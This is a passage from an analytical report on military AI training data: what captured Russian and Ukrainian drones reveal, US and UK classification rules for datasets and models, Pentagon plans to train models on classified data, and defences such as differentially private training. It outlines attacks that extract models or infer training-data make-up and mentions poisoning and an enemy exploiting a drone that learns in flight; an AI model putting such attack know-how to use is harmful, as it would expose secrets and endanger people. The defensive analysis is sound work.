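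Analysts can learn more about Russian priorities from even this fragment than from the parts. If the accounts are right, somebody collected and labelled pictures of civilian fuel equipment, and a model trained on them flew on a weapon. With a university dataset, an analyst has to guess whether any armed force uses the categories. The drone's developers might still have borrowed the category from a civilian dataset, but they would have had to decide to let the drone attack what it found.

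The evidence for the hardware is better than for the software. Reporters photographed modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. All these accounts rely on what Ukrainian officials and experts told one newspaper about the contents of the code.

The accounts also differ on which drones supplied the data. Meduza refers to the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to modules from the attack and from intact test drones, while the Norwegian site Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) mentions only drones that didn't explode. Tu.no also describes the images as ones the drone took in flight, which would show what its camera saw. Meduza and Tom's Hardware describe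 them as images loaded beforehand for navigation, which would show where the Russians planned to send the drone.

No account reports how often the model makes mistakes. The crash doesn't show this either, because the drone hit a building on its way to the target, which looks like a failure to avoid an obstacle rather than to recognise one. To measure the errors, investigators would need to run the model on their own pictures and count what it missed or confused. The weights must have been on any module that could run the model, and whoever extracts them can also try the attacks on training data that researchers have tested in laboratories. But the published accounts mention only code and images, so it is unclear whether the Ukrainians have a working copy.

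The code around a model can matter as much as the model. The invented army's drone might recognise all six kinds of vehicle but attack only howitzers, and only when its confidence exceeds 0.8. An enemy who had only the weights would learn the six categories but not the rule for attacking.

### The Hornet

The Hornet is a fixed-wing strike drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces captured and dismantled one but did not get the software that makes it work.

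The claim about the software is poorly sourced. Euromaidan Press relays a report from Defense Express and names no one who examined the drone. It doesn't explain whether the Russians found the memory encrypted, erased or smashed, or whether they haven't announced what they read. It mainly argues that copying the airframe does not give Russia the Hornet's abilities, which would be true of almost any AI drone.

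Published Russian analyses offer some indirect support. Shumlianskyi relied on them and on press reports to avoid telling Russia anything new. They describe the hardware in great detail, down to the make of the battery cells and the radio frequencies, but what they say about targets is based on the weapons' behaviour. Because some Hornets turned aside to attack infantry, Shumlianskyi suggests that mobile fire teams may be on the list of priority targets. An analyst who had the list wouldn't need to guess, but Russian intelligence could have it and keep it from the people who write about wreckage in public.

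The Hornet's behaviour is an especially poor guide to its target categories if a person chooses what to attack. According to Shumlianskyi, the software shows the operator the types of target it has detected, and the operator decides which to attack. But the Russian defence ministry, in TASS's *Burevestnik volunteer fighters destroy Ukraine's Martian-2 attack UAVs*, describes the same drone as capable of autonomous search and engagement. If Shumlianskyi is right, many burnt-out trucks show that operators prefer to attack trucks, and the model may recognise many other things that they ignore.

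Svitlyk (2026), in *Weapons of Ukraine's Victory*, lists target categories for the Hornet: trucks, armoured vehicles, artillery, personnel and radar stations. Svitlyk gives no source for the list, and anyone who had watched the published strike videos could have drawn up a similar one.

Encryption may explain why the Molniya gave away more than the Hornet, but no one has established that the Hornet's software was encrypted. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software because an opponent can copy hardware within weeks. The Hornet also has a programmable self-destruction mode, though Shumlianskyi does not report whether it erases the memory. Physical damage could also account for the difference, because some of the Molniyas were nearly intact while much of what the Russians have is debris. The comparison suggests that an owner should plan for some drones to land intact.

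### Getting a model out of a device

Laboratory researchers may treat extraction as a preliminary step. In *FIRA*, a study of drone crashes, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology assume that an investigator either receives the drone's software and model from the owner or extracts them with existing tools. They did not test that assumption on a captured weapon, and their 48 crashes were simulated, so the work does not show how well encryption or chip damage would prevent extraction.

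Their research raises a different problem for owners of drones that keep training in flight, because the model on board gradually departs from the copy at the ground station. An enemy that captures such a drone gets the latest version, while the owner may have only the old one. In one simulated case, an enemy marked its tanks, waited for the drone to learn to follow the mark, and then removed the mark. Someone holding the drone's model could discover that weakness before the owner did. The team proposes that the drone send home the most important changes to its weights as it flies.

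Routine retraining helps the owner by making a captured model out of date. Kronshtadt, which makes the Orion drone, has developed a system for retraining recognition models on a user's own footage. CSIS describes versions for permanent airbases, field units and air force headquarters. If field units retrained their own models, two drones with identical parts could make different mistakes, and capturing one would reveal less about the other.

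### What owners announce themselves

Governments sometimes describe what their software does without anyone capturing it. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry explained how its mid-range drones tell decoys from real equipment. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*, the software compares an object's shape, surface and engine heat. The ministry also said the drones can pick out the launcher or radar at an air defence site.

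A Russian officer would learn from this that Ukraine has considered decoys and which kinds of evidence its drones use. A list of parts would not reveal either. But the description is general, and the ministry gave no figures for how often the drones are fooled. The ministry also had an interest in persuading Russia that decoys are a waste of money.

Captured hardware could help test such a claim. Comparing engine heat requires a thermal camera, and the Hornets that Shumlianskyi describes mostly carry daytime cameras. The ministry may have been describing other drones or a newer Hornet, or it may have credited the whole fleet with an ability that only a few drones have.

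## Rules for classifying and handling military training data

An army can decide in advance which of its data, label schemes and models to keep secret, though it can't stop an enemy from recovering a crashed drone. Suppose the invented army follows American rules. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification (confidential, secret and top secret) based on how much disclosure could damage national security. An official with the power to classify must be able to identify or describe the damage. The government must own or control the information, which must concern one of eight listed subjects. The list includes weapons systems and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", but not AI. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified.

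These rules work well for written documents. The order requires markings that show which portions of a document are classified, so an official could mark the paragraph about camouflage nets in the army's annotation guidelines as secret and leave the rest unclassified. The label scheme is just as easy to mark. Datasets are harder to mark because images that are harmless individually may reveal a secret together. Models are harder still because nobody can identify which weights encode a secret.

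### When unclassified images become secret together

Section 1.7(e) of the order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards and that the items don't reveal individually. Officials call this classification by compilation. A NASA regulation, *14 CFR 1203.302* (2013), defines a compilation as an aggregate of existing unclassified items.

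The invented army's training data has 40,000 labelled examples. Suppose each is a separate photograph, and an official has checked every one and found nothing secret. The official must now decide whether to classify the collection as a whole.

| What an outsider holds | What it reveals | Would one photograph reveal this? | Case for classifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph of a bridge-layer | The army has filmed a bridge-layer | Yes | None |
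| All 40,000, unsorted | The range, the seasons, the cameras and, after a lot of work, the mix of vehicles | Only in part | Weak |
| The same photographs under six category names | What the army wants its drone to report | No | Moderate |
| The names and the counts | Only 150 examples, or 0.4%, are bridge-layers | No | Strongest |

To classify the last row, the official has to describe the damage. An enemy planning a river crossing might learn that its bridge-layers have a better chance than its tanks of getting past the drones. That is a vulnerability of a weapons system, and no single photograph reveals it, so both conditions of section 1.7(e) seem to be met. But this reasoning applies only if the dataset trained a model that is in service. If the dataset was only for a trial, the official might doubt the damage enough that the order would require leaving the collection unclassified.

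Specialists have disagreed for decades about whether classifying a compilation of unclassified items makes sense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification of Compilations of Information*, essentially an article from 1992, argues that if every item is truly unclassified, the compilation should be too, because an enemy can gather the items and assemble them. It also argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing any number of them together does no damage either.

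The argument that a collection reveals no more than its individual images is wrong for statistical facts. No single image reveals what share of a collection shows desert, but a random sample of 1,000 images gives a good estimate. The argument that an enemy could gather the images anyway is better, but it applies only to images the enemy can get. Unclassified photographs on the army's own servers may not be public.

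The article also treats compilations differently if the compiler has added expert judgement. Labelling adds such judgement, so even someone who accepts the article's argument could classify the sorted collection and leave the individual photographs unclassified.

Deciding how many unclassified items become classified when combined is a harder problem. The article cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, and asks whether the locations of 23 silos, or 498, should be classified. Someone who has 23 silo locations knows only those 23, but a random sample of training data reveals much more than its size suggests. If the army divided its photographs at random among ten labelling firms, each would get 4,000, including about 15 of bridge-layers. A firm that knew it had a tenth of the collection would usually find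 between 11 and 19 and could estimate the total at 110 to 190, so splitting the work would barely hide the shortage.

The army could instead divide the footage by clip, which would make the estimate much rougher if all the bridge-layers appear in a few clips. Or it could follow the article's keystone principle, under which at least one piece of a secret must itself be secret. The army would then classify the 150 bridge-layer photographs and leave the other 39,850 open.

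Courts have said little about this. In the 1970s the Pentagon classified lists of unclassified report titles because it believed the lists revealed trends in military research, much as category names might. According to the article, a federal court in 1976 ordered the release of every unclassified entry, which in effect released the list, but did not rule on whether the Pentagon had classified the compilation properly.

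Data volumes have since made the question more pressing. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy, under an earlier order with the same wording, told its classifiers to consider classification by compilation because its networks held so much data. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced internally in October 2026 that it would try out an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. An Air Force notice had cited frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million printed pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought automation could reduce mistakes but might also produce them faster. DefenseScoop adds that quicker declassification could make it easier for an adversary to work out secrets from separately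 released pieces. A program that checks one photograph at a time would miss the bridge-layer problem.

### Whether a model inherits the classification of its data

If the army classifies 150 of its 40,000 training photographs and trains its model on all of them, it has to decide whether the model is classified too.

Under the White House order, anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. ClearanceJobs' *What you need to know about derivative classification* (2020) gives the example of a summary that takes only a few sentences from the top-secret part of one document and the rest from less sensitive material. The whole summary is top secret unless security officials decide otherwise.

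It is unclear whether training a model counts as reproducing, extracting or summarising. The provision refers to "newly created documents", by which its drafters in 2009 probably meant reports and slides. People who work on the question have given at least three answers.

The simplest rule is that a model takes the classification level of its most highly classified training example. *Securing Sensitive AI*, by the contractor Everforth ECS, states as fact that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification", but this is not an official rule. Many security officers would probably apply it anyway out of caution.

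Another answer is to classify the model by what it can reveal. A blog post from Canisius University describes a hypothetical language model on a secret-level network that works out a top-secret fact from secret material. The post argues that the model would then be top secret, and that its owner would have to take it offline and start wiping the machine. This applies classification by compilation to a model, which could then be classified higher than any item it learned from.

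Tal Feldman, a law student at Yale, takes nearly the opposite view. Feldman argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that weights are statistical patterns, not records, so rules on storing, searching and deleting records make no sense for them. Feldman accepts that models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, but thinks that safeguards such as differential privacy and output filters increasingly control this.

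Feldman discusses different rules, which protect information about Americans rather than military secrets. In November 2024 the office that oversees US intelligence agencies issued interim guidance on large general-purpose models. Under this guidance, an agency that fine-tunes a model on protected information it has collected must follow its existing rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing that information. The guidance adds that other restrictions on handling intelligence may apply, but it does not state what classification the fine-tuned model should have.

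The guidance judges purchased models by what data the agency can get out of them, and fine-tuned models by what data the agency put in. According to a summary, *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, buying a model does not in itself count as collecting its training data. Whether it counts depends partly on whether the agency can access the data in its original form. Feldman objects mainly to the test for fine-tuned models, which he expects to discourage agencies from adapting models themselves and push them towards commercial ones that they can't inspect. The office promised to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman reports that it had not publicly issued a revision.

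British policy leaves a similar gap. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), a directive on making military AI dependable, applies the ordinary principles of confidentiality, integrity and availability to AI, but its passages on security don't set a classification level for a model trained on classified data.

The experiments on models don't fully support any of the three answers. The source rule is easy to apply but can be far too strict. One secret photograph among 40,000 would make the whole model secret, even if the army had trained it with enough differential privacy that the photograph had little effect on it. A rule based on what a model reveals is fairer, but someone has to measure what it reveals, and a failed attempt at extraction doesn't prove that a better one would fail. Feldman's argument is stronger for single records than for the facts an army cares about most,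 such as the share of its images that show snow, because weights can hold those statistical patterns.

Inheritance also matters because, if the army's model is secret, so is every drone that carries it, and the army sends these drones over enemy territory and sometimes loses them. A captured drone would remain classified, since under the order an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify anything. The army might therefore train the drone's model only on unclassified images and accept a lower score for bridge-layers, or use the secret images and rely on technical protection.

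Marking also works better for datasets than for models. When classified material is a small part of a document, the order directs officials to put it in a classified addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate more widely. The 150 photographs could similarly go in a separate folder, but after training their influence is mixed into the same weights as that of the other training data.

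### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* calls this a significant change. Commercial language models were already answering questions about classified material but had not been trained on it. Earlier training contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data.

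The training would take place in a data centre approved for classified projects. The companies would supply a copy of a model, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed.

In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, said the main risk was that if one model served the whole department, it could give classified information to people without the right clearance. He did not expect the information to reach the public, because the models would be separate military versions.

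Former intelligence officers have made the same point about need-to-know, the practice of showing people only the secrets their work requires. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured. An analyst who works on Iraq should not see spies' reports on Chinese military technology. If the analyst's AI assistant had learned from those reports, the analyst could ask it for the spies' names.

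The assistant might not answer correctly. In the experiments on language models, a small model that had seen each text once was very unlikely to repeat it, though repeated training on a small collection increases the risk. Even a small risk would be enough for an intelligence agency to object. The risk is also hard to test for, because testers would have to think of every question an uncleared user might ask.

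Raymond's company sells an alternative called retrieval-augmented generation. The secrets stay in a searchable library outside the model. When the Iraq analyst asks a question, the software searches the library for documents the analyst is allowed to use and passes them to the model, which writes an answer. The model was never trained on the documents, and many such systems erase the conversation afterwards.

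With retrieval, secrecy depends on controlling access to the stored documents. Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, relays a warning from Ron Wilcom, of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, that a system which doesn't strictly enforce classification levels could fetch a document the analyst isn't cleared to see. But officials know how to check who can open a file and can correct a mistake by changing the permissions, which is simpler than removing a secret from a model's weights. Retrieval wouldn't help the invented army's drone much, because a small vehicle detector has to learn from images to recognise anything.

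Since March the Pentagon has mostly expanded the use of commercial models on classified networks. It was already pressing for this in February, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy their AI on those networks, according to Martin (2026), *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Using a model on a classified network doesn't require training it on classified data, so these agreements are not evidence that the March plan went ahead.

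*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and that were released in September. The companies had agreed to build prototypes, which became the basis for the tools on the classified networks. One document describes a custom OpenAI model that would rarely refuse requests. OpenAI told Biddle that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). A custom model might involve training on military data, but those data would not necessarily be classified. It is unclear whether any company has started such training.

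The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, shortly before the March report, strengthens the case for retrieval. The department had been using Anthropic's models for classified work but decided to replace them, and by September it had moved about 90% of that work to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). With retrieval, the secrets stay in a library that the department can connect to a new model. If the secrets are in the weights, the department has to train the replacement on them again and then guard or destroy the old weights.

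### What current guidance and law cover

Some official texts on the security of AI data are much more concerned with tampering than with leakage. One example is the joint guidance that the NSA and its partners issued in May 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), one of the partners, publishes a table that matches each stage of an AI system's life with the risks to its data: a compromised data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and inputs that drift away from the training data. All three risks concern whether the data are right, rather than who has read them.

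The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), has the same emphasis. It warns that someone could insert false data or alter metadata, and mentions defence targeting as a field where this would be especially harmful. Many of the measures in the guidance would also help against theft, including strict access controls, secure storage and transmission, and monitoring for data breaches. An army that used them to keep intruders from relabelling its photographs of bridge-layers would also make the photographs harder to copy. However, the three named risks don't include the model itself giving information away.

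NIST's 2025 terminology covers both poisoning and attacks that infer facts about training data. It defines and categorizes these attacks but doesn't require anyone to prevent them.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 has more force because it is a law. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security, and lists threats that include data leakage and model tampering. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that the department buys, covering data poisoning and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. The act leaves the details to the department, so its effect depends on what officials write into the policy and contracts.

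The Department of Defense also has an *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, with tables of security priorities for cybersecurity staff and data scientists to consult as they build a system.

In Britain, JSP 936 requires defence teams to analyse threats to the whole data supply chain, to suppliers and to the development environment. Teams must report any remaining weaknesses to whoever is responsible for the risk. The directive treats accidental data loss and adversarial action as separate aspects of security, so it covers both leakage and tampering, though in general terms. The British and American cyber agencies have also issued guidelines for AI developers. Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* shows that these mention both the extraction of sensitive information from models and the poisoning of training data.

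| Text | Status | Leakage | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AI data security guidance, 2025 | Advice | Covered by some of the measures, but not a named risk | The main concern |
| NIST terminology, 2025 | Definitions | Yes | Yes |
| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2026 | Law | Yes | Yes |
| JSP 936, 2024 | Directive for UK defence | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| US-UK guidelines | Advice | Yes | Yes |

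Export law may also apply. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that US rules on exporting weapons cover information and data, and they think the official munitions list may already include training data for some military AI. They argue that governments should focus on data because AI systems differ from other software in what they learn, and that limits on releasing weights do little because attackers can extract training data and copy models through queries alone. This second argument is probably too pessimistic for a military detector, which an enemy can rarely query freely.

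### Who may label the images

Secrecy rules also limit who can do the labelling. If the army classifies its bridge-layer photographs, it can't send them to anonymous crowd workers, as Google did with images for Project Maven in 2017. It needs labellers with security clearances, who are harder to find and cost more. The NGA's contract with Enabled Intelligence shows that at least one agency will spend heavily on a specialist American firm.

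The Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to give employees the classification guidance they need to mark new material correctly. Under the White House order, people who apply such markings must be trained at least every two years. If a contractor's employee produces something that seems to need classification, but the government hasn't authorised that employee to classify it, the employee must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

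These rules could be hard for a labeller to apply. Suppose the army's guide classifies any "substantially complete" set of bridge-layer labels. The labeller would have to judge whether 100 of the 150 is substantially complete. *Classification of Compilations of Information* objects to this wording in a guide for communications equipment, because applying it requires a new classification decision, which ordinary staff have no authority to make. A fixed number would be easier to follow, but it would be arbitrary, and the labeller might not know how many photographs other people had already labelled.

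Using cleared workers probably reduces the risk of casual exposure much more than the risk of betrayal. Clearance checks might have kept Maven's images away from unknown users of a commercial platform, but they did not stop Snowden from leaking the SKYNET slides. Moving the work to one firm also concentrates it, so an intelligence service knows where to look for people to bribe and networks to break into.

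An army could reduce its need for cleared labellers by having them do only the sensitive part. Uncleared workers might draw a box around every vehicle in unclassified footage and label each one "vehicle". A small cleared team would then sort the boxes into the six categories. The uncleared workers would still see the images, but not the category names or the rules for borderline cases. The cleared team would also have to check for missed vehicles.

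### Sharing data with allies

Secrecy is a disadvantage when allies need the same data. In 2026 Ukraine opened battlefield data to its allies for training AI. Its forces have years of footage of Russian equipment in real fighting, which test ranges can't reproduce. Allies can use this footage to build better models, which Ukraine may benefit from while the war is still going on.

Ukraine probably gives away less by this than another country would, because Russia already knows what its own tanks look like and positions on the front change quickly. Russia would learn more from details such as the height and quality of the cameras, the categories that Ukrainian labellers use, and which Russian vehicles rarely appear. If the footage included hardly any examples of a new type of vehicle, Russia might reasonably guess that Ukrainian models would recognise it poorly.

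The risk of theft depends on how Ukraine gives its allies access to the data. If it hands over copies, each ally's network becomes another place to steal them from, and Ukraine can't get them back. Wallin raised a similar concern about American secrets in his comments to DefenseScoop, asking whether an adversary could get information through a partner that it couldn't get from the United States. If allies train their models on computers that Ukraine controls, the images stay on those computers, but the allies take the weights away. Someone who stole the weights might be able to estimate the make-up of the training data, though with much more effort and less certainty than if they had the images.

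American rules give a supplier some protection. Under the White House order, officials must protect information from a foreign government at least as strictly as that government requires, and they presume that its unauthorised disclosure would damage national security. So if Ukraine marked a batch of images as secret, an American agency could not lower their classification for convenience. It is again unclear whether the same duty would apply to a model trained on them.

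The British rules on sharing, in JSP 936, cover ethical use rather than data security. Before sharing AI or related data with another country, a senior officer should check as far as possible that the partner's use would fit British policy on responsible AI. Britain also requires a statement of ethical assurance for foreign AI that it uses. A partner could satisfy these checks and still keep the data on a badly protected server.

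Too much secrecy is also dangerous in a coalition. Wallin pointed out that over-classified information may not reach the partners who need it in time. If the invented army hides the shortage of bridge-layers in its training data from an ally that uses the same drone, the ally may assume there are none on a riverbank when the drone has failed to detect them.

### Listing what went into a model

Many military models come from companies, and a buyer may want a list of each model's training data and components. American law already goes some way towards this for intelligence agencies by requiring documentation of the data used to train models and of capabilities bought from third parties, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Director of National Intelligence must also keep policies on documentation and audits and review them every year, according to a PolicyRisk summary.

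Suppliers have commercial reasons to resist long lists of their training data. A company's choice of data may be its main advantage, and a competitor could learn from a list what it would otherwise have to discover by experiment. The law also can't make suppliers document what they don't know, and a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's public model may not know what that model was originally trained on.

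One reason to require a list is that it helps with testing. If the invented army had bought its detector, its testers would know from a table of counts to film more bridge-layers before trusting the score of 42. A list of components would also help the army find every affected drone if a widely used public model turned out to contain a backdoor.

Lawyers also need documentation of the training data. The directive JSP 936 requires British teams to take legal advice from the beginning of an AI project, including on the data. In the disputed accounts of Lavender, officers said the training data labelled civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If the officers were right, a reviewer might never have discovered this from the system's scores alone, but could have objected before anyone used the system if given the label scheme and the sources of the examples.

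The argument against such a list is that it would be extremely useful to an enemy. It would put the categories, counts and known gaps in one file, and an outsider who had it would have little need to attack the model. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) includes training data, testing data, model architectures and weights in the data supply chain, and recommends different protections for different components. A list that covers all of them mixes harmless facts, such as the name of a public model, with sensitive ones, such as the share of images from a particular sensor.

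The two sides are partly arguing about different readers. Testers and lawyers need to see the list, but they don't need it to be public. JSP 936 seems to aim for this kind of limited access. It requires teams to consider security and intellectual property when they explain a system. Teams with good reason to withhold something should find another way to give people enough understanding. For high-risk products, the person responsible for the decision should get relevant information about how developers built and tested the AI.

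Even with restricted access, a supplier may distrust the government's evaluators, especially if they also work with its competitors. An official could also decide that the list, as a compilation, reveals a weakness and classify it as secret, even if each line is unclassified. Any uncleared engineer at the supplier who is supposed to fix the problem then couldn't read it.

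## Technical protections and what they cost

Classification rules can't protect a model once an enemy holds the drone that carries it. Engineers can change how they train the model, what it outputs and how the drone stores it. Each change addresses a different leak, and most of them reduce accuracy, add expense or make the system less convenient to use.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy protects single training examples, so it addresses membership inference and the extraction of particular images or texts. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, describe the procedure, which repeats these steps:

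1. Draw a random batch in which every training image has the same small chance of appearing.
2. For each image separately, calculate the gradient, which is the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that image.
3. Clip the gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to C, so that no image can move the model further than that.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and adjust the weights by the result.
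5. Update epsilon with a program called a privacy accountant, and stop before it exceeds the chosen limit.

If the clipping limit C is 1, a typical picture of a cargo truck with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps its full influence, while an unusual picture with a gradient of length 8 keeps an eighth of its influence. The added noise then hides most of any single picture's remaining influence. By the standard formula, halving epsilon requires twice as much noise, and doubling the number of training images halves the noise required.

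Mokhtari and colleagues measured the loss in performance on EyePACS, a collection of eye photographs that doctors grade for diabetic damage. It has 35,126 training images, close to the invented army's 40,000. The scores are AUC in percent, where 50 is no better than guessing.

| What the researchers trained | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of a network pre-trained on public photographs | 83.6 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 69.3 |
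| Only the last layer of that network | 73.2 | 69.1 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| The same network from scratch | 62.0 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.5 |

A guarantee of ε = 8 lowered the score of the best of these models by about three points, while ε = 1 lowered it by 14. But ε = 8 is a weak guarantee, because its mathematical limit on membership inference rules out almost nothing unless the adversary has to avoid false alarms. The true loss could be larger, because the best published model without privacy scores 95.1 on EyePACS.

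Results on everyday photographs look much better. A network pre-trained on public photographs reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that this success doesn't carry over to medical images, which look less like the public photographs. Infrared and radar images are probably more like the medical images in this respect. DP-SGD also rules out batch normalisation, a common component of image models, because it mixes information from different images before DP-SGD can clip each image's contribution.

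Without pre-training, the best DP-SGD accuracies on CIFAR-10 are 81.4% at ε = 8 and 56.4% at ε = 1. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% at ε = 1 with a new method, but this method protects the images and not their labels. That might be acceptable for pictures of trucks, but an army training a model to name the transmitter behind each intercepted signal would need to keep the labels secret.

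### Why rare categories lose most

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains why the loss of accuracy is uneven. A model can recognise a typical example from features that many images share, but it often has to memorise details to recognise an unusual one, and clipping and noise suppress that memorisation. In the paper's analysis of a simple network, the useful signal for a category grows with its number of examples, while the noise is the same for every category.

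Suppose the invented army's engineers run 1,000 steps with 1% of the images in each batch, so that each image appears about ten times. They set C to 1 and the standard deviation of the noise in each step to 1.5, which gives an epsilon of roughly 1. Over the whole run, the noise in any one direction adds up to about 1.5 × √1,000, or 47. One image can contribute at most about 10, so the noise hides its contribution.

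A feature that all 150 bridge-layer images share, such as the folded bridge, could contribute up to 1,500, so the model should learn it. But suppose 4% of the images in each category show the vehicle at dusk. For cargo trucks, that is 760 images and a contribution of up to 7,600. For bridge-layers, it is six images and at most 60, barely more than the noise. The model would learn what trucks look like at dusk but might not learn what bridge-layers look like at dusk.

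Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested the idea at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. With DP-SGD, accuracy was much lower for unusual images than for typical ones, while without it the two were nearly the same. The unusual images came from categories of ordinary size, so the test doesn't measure accuracy on a category with 150 examples, though the theory suggests it would be poor. The theory also suggests that adding more unusual examples, which normally helps, may stop helping once the noise is large enough.

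The privacy guarantee also has to cover whole vehicles, not just single images. With 30 frames of each of five bridge-layers, ε = 8 per image becomes ε = 240 per vehicle, which is no meaningful protection. The engineers could instead clip the combined contribution of each vehicle's frames, but the model would then have only five bridge-layer records and couldn't learn much from them while hiding the presence of any one. Mokhtari and colleagues passed over most public collections of eye photographs because they had fewer than 100 images, too few for differential privacy to work well.

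Some defences against membership inference give up the mathematical guarantee to keep more accuracy. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) trains a model to be less confident about its training examples and also alters its outputs once it is in use. An enemy who has the weights can run the model without altering the outputs. *MIST* (2023) concentrates on the most exposed training examples, which in an army's data may well be the rare ones, but it is designed to resist attackers who can only query the model.

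### Hiding the make-up of the data

Differential privacy barely reduces distribution inference, so Stock and colleagues tried to remove a chosen property from trained models. The owner trains a meta-classifier, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the model's weights until the meta-classifier gives each possibility a 50% probability. Before the adjustment, the meta-classifiers were right at least 99% of the time. The adjustment worked against the meta-classifier it was based on and reduced the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

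New meta-classifiers could still find the property, so the team repeated the process against 15 of them in turn and tested the result on five others. The average accuracy of those five moved close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve, but individual results varied widely. Some were still right about most or all of the 200 models, and others were now confidently wrong about most of them. An attacker who learned that a meta-classifier was reliably wrong could reverse its answers.

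Stock and colleagues then looked for the reason. Two meta-classifiers trained in the same way relied on different weights in the same model. A standard method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, without any information about the property, separated the models well enough to identify the property 87% of the time for handwritten digits and 72% for faces. It failed on census records. For image models, at least, the property seems to affect so many weights that nobody can remove it afterwards without damaging the model.

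Changing the images before training looked more promising.

| Training data and property | Change before training | Attacker's accuracy (50% is guessing) | Effect on the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits: whether the images had an increased gamma value (a brightness setting) | Smooth random noise | 100% → 51% | −1.3 points |
| Faces: ethnic make-up | Smooth random noise | 86.5% → 52% | −13 points |
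| Faces: ethnic make-up | Scattered black and white pixels | 86.5% → 53% | −4.4 points |
| Faces: ethnic make-up | Mirrored copies | 86.5% → 76.5% | +3.1 points |

These figures probably overstate the protection, because the attacker's shadow models used unaltered images. Stock and colleagues expect that an attacker who made the same changes to their own images would do better. A state that captures a drone would have time to try several different changes.

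Hartmann and colleagues propose changing what the model learns. In ordinary training, a model learns any pattern that helps it recognise an object, such as the sand that camels usually stand on. Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation, divides the training data by source and looks for features that work equally well in every group, such as the hump. A model that ignores the sand also reveals less about who photographed the camels. Hartmann and colleagues found that models trained this way were more resistant to attackers trying to determine whether a particular party had contributed data, in some cases with no loss of accuracy. The invented army filmed nearly all of its bridge-layers on the concrete apron, so it would have to film more of them elsewhere before this method could stop its model learning the apron.

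Two 2026 papers, *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* and *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, use further training as a defence. Given the failure of the 15 rounds, any such method should be judged by how well it works against attackers its designers did not train against.

### Synthetic training data

An army could train its model on computer-generated images of vehicles instead of photographs. The model would then hold no trace of where or when real vehicles were filmed, and the engineers could choose how many images of each vehicle to include. If they generated 5,000 of each, an enemy who worked out the proportions would learn nothing about the shortage of real bridge-layers.

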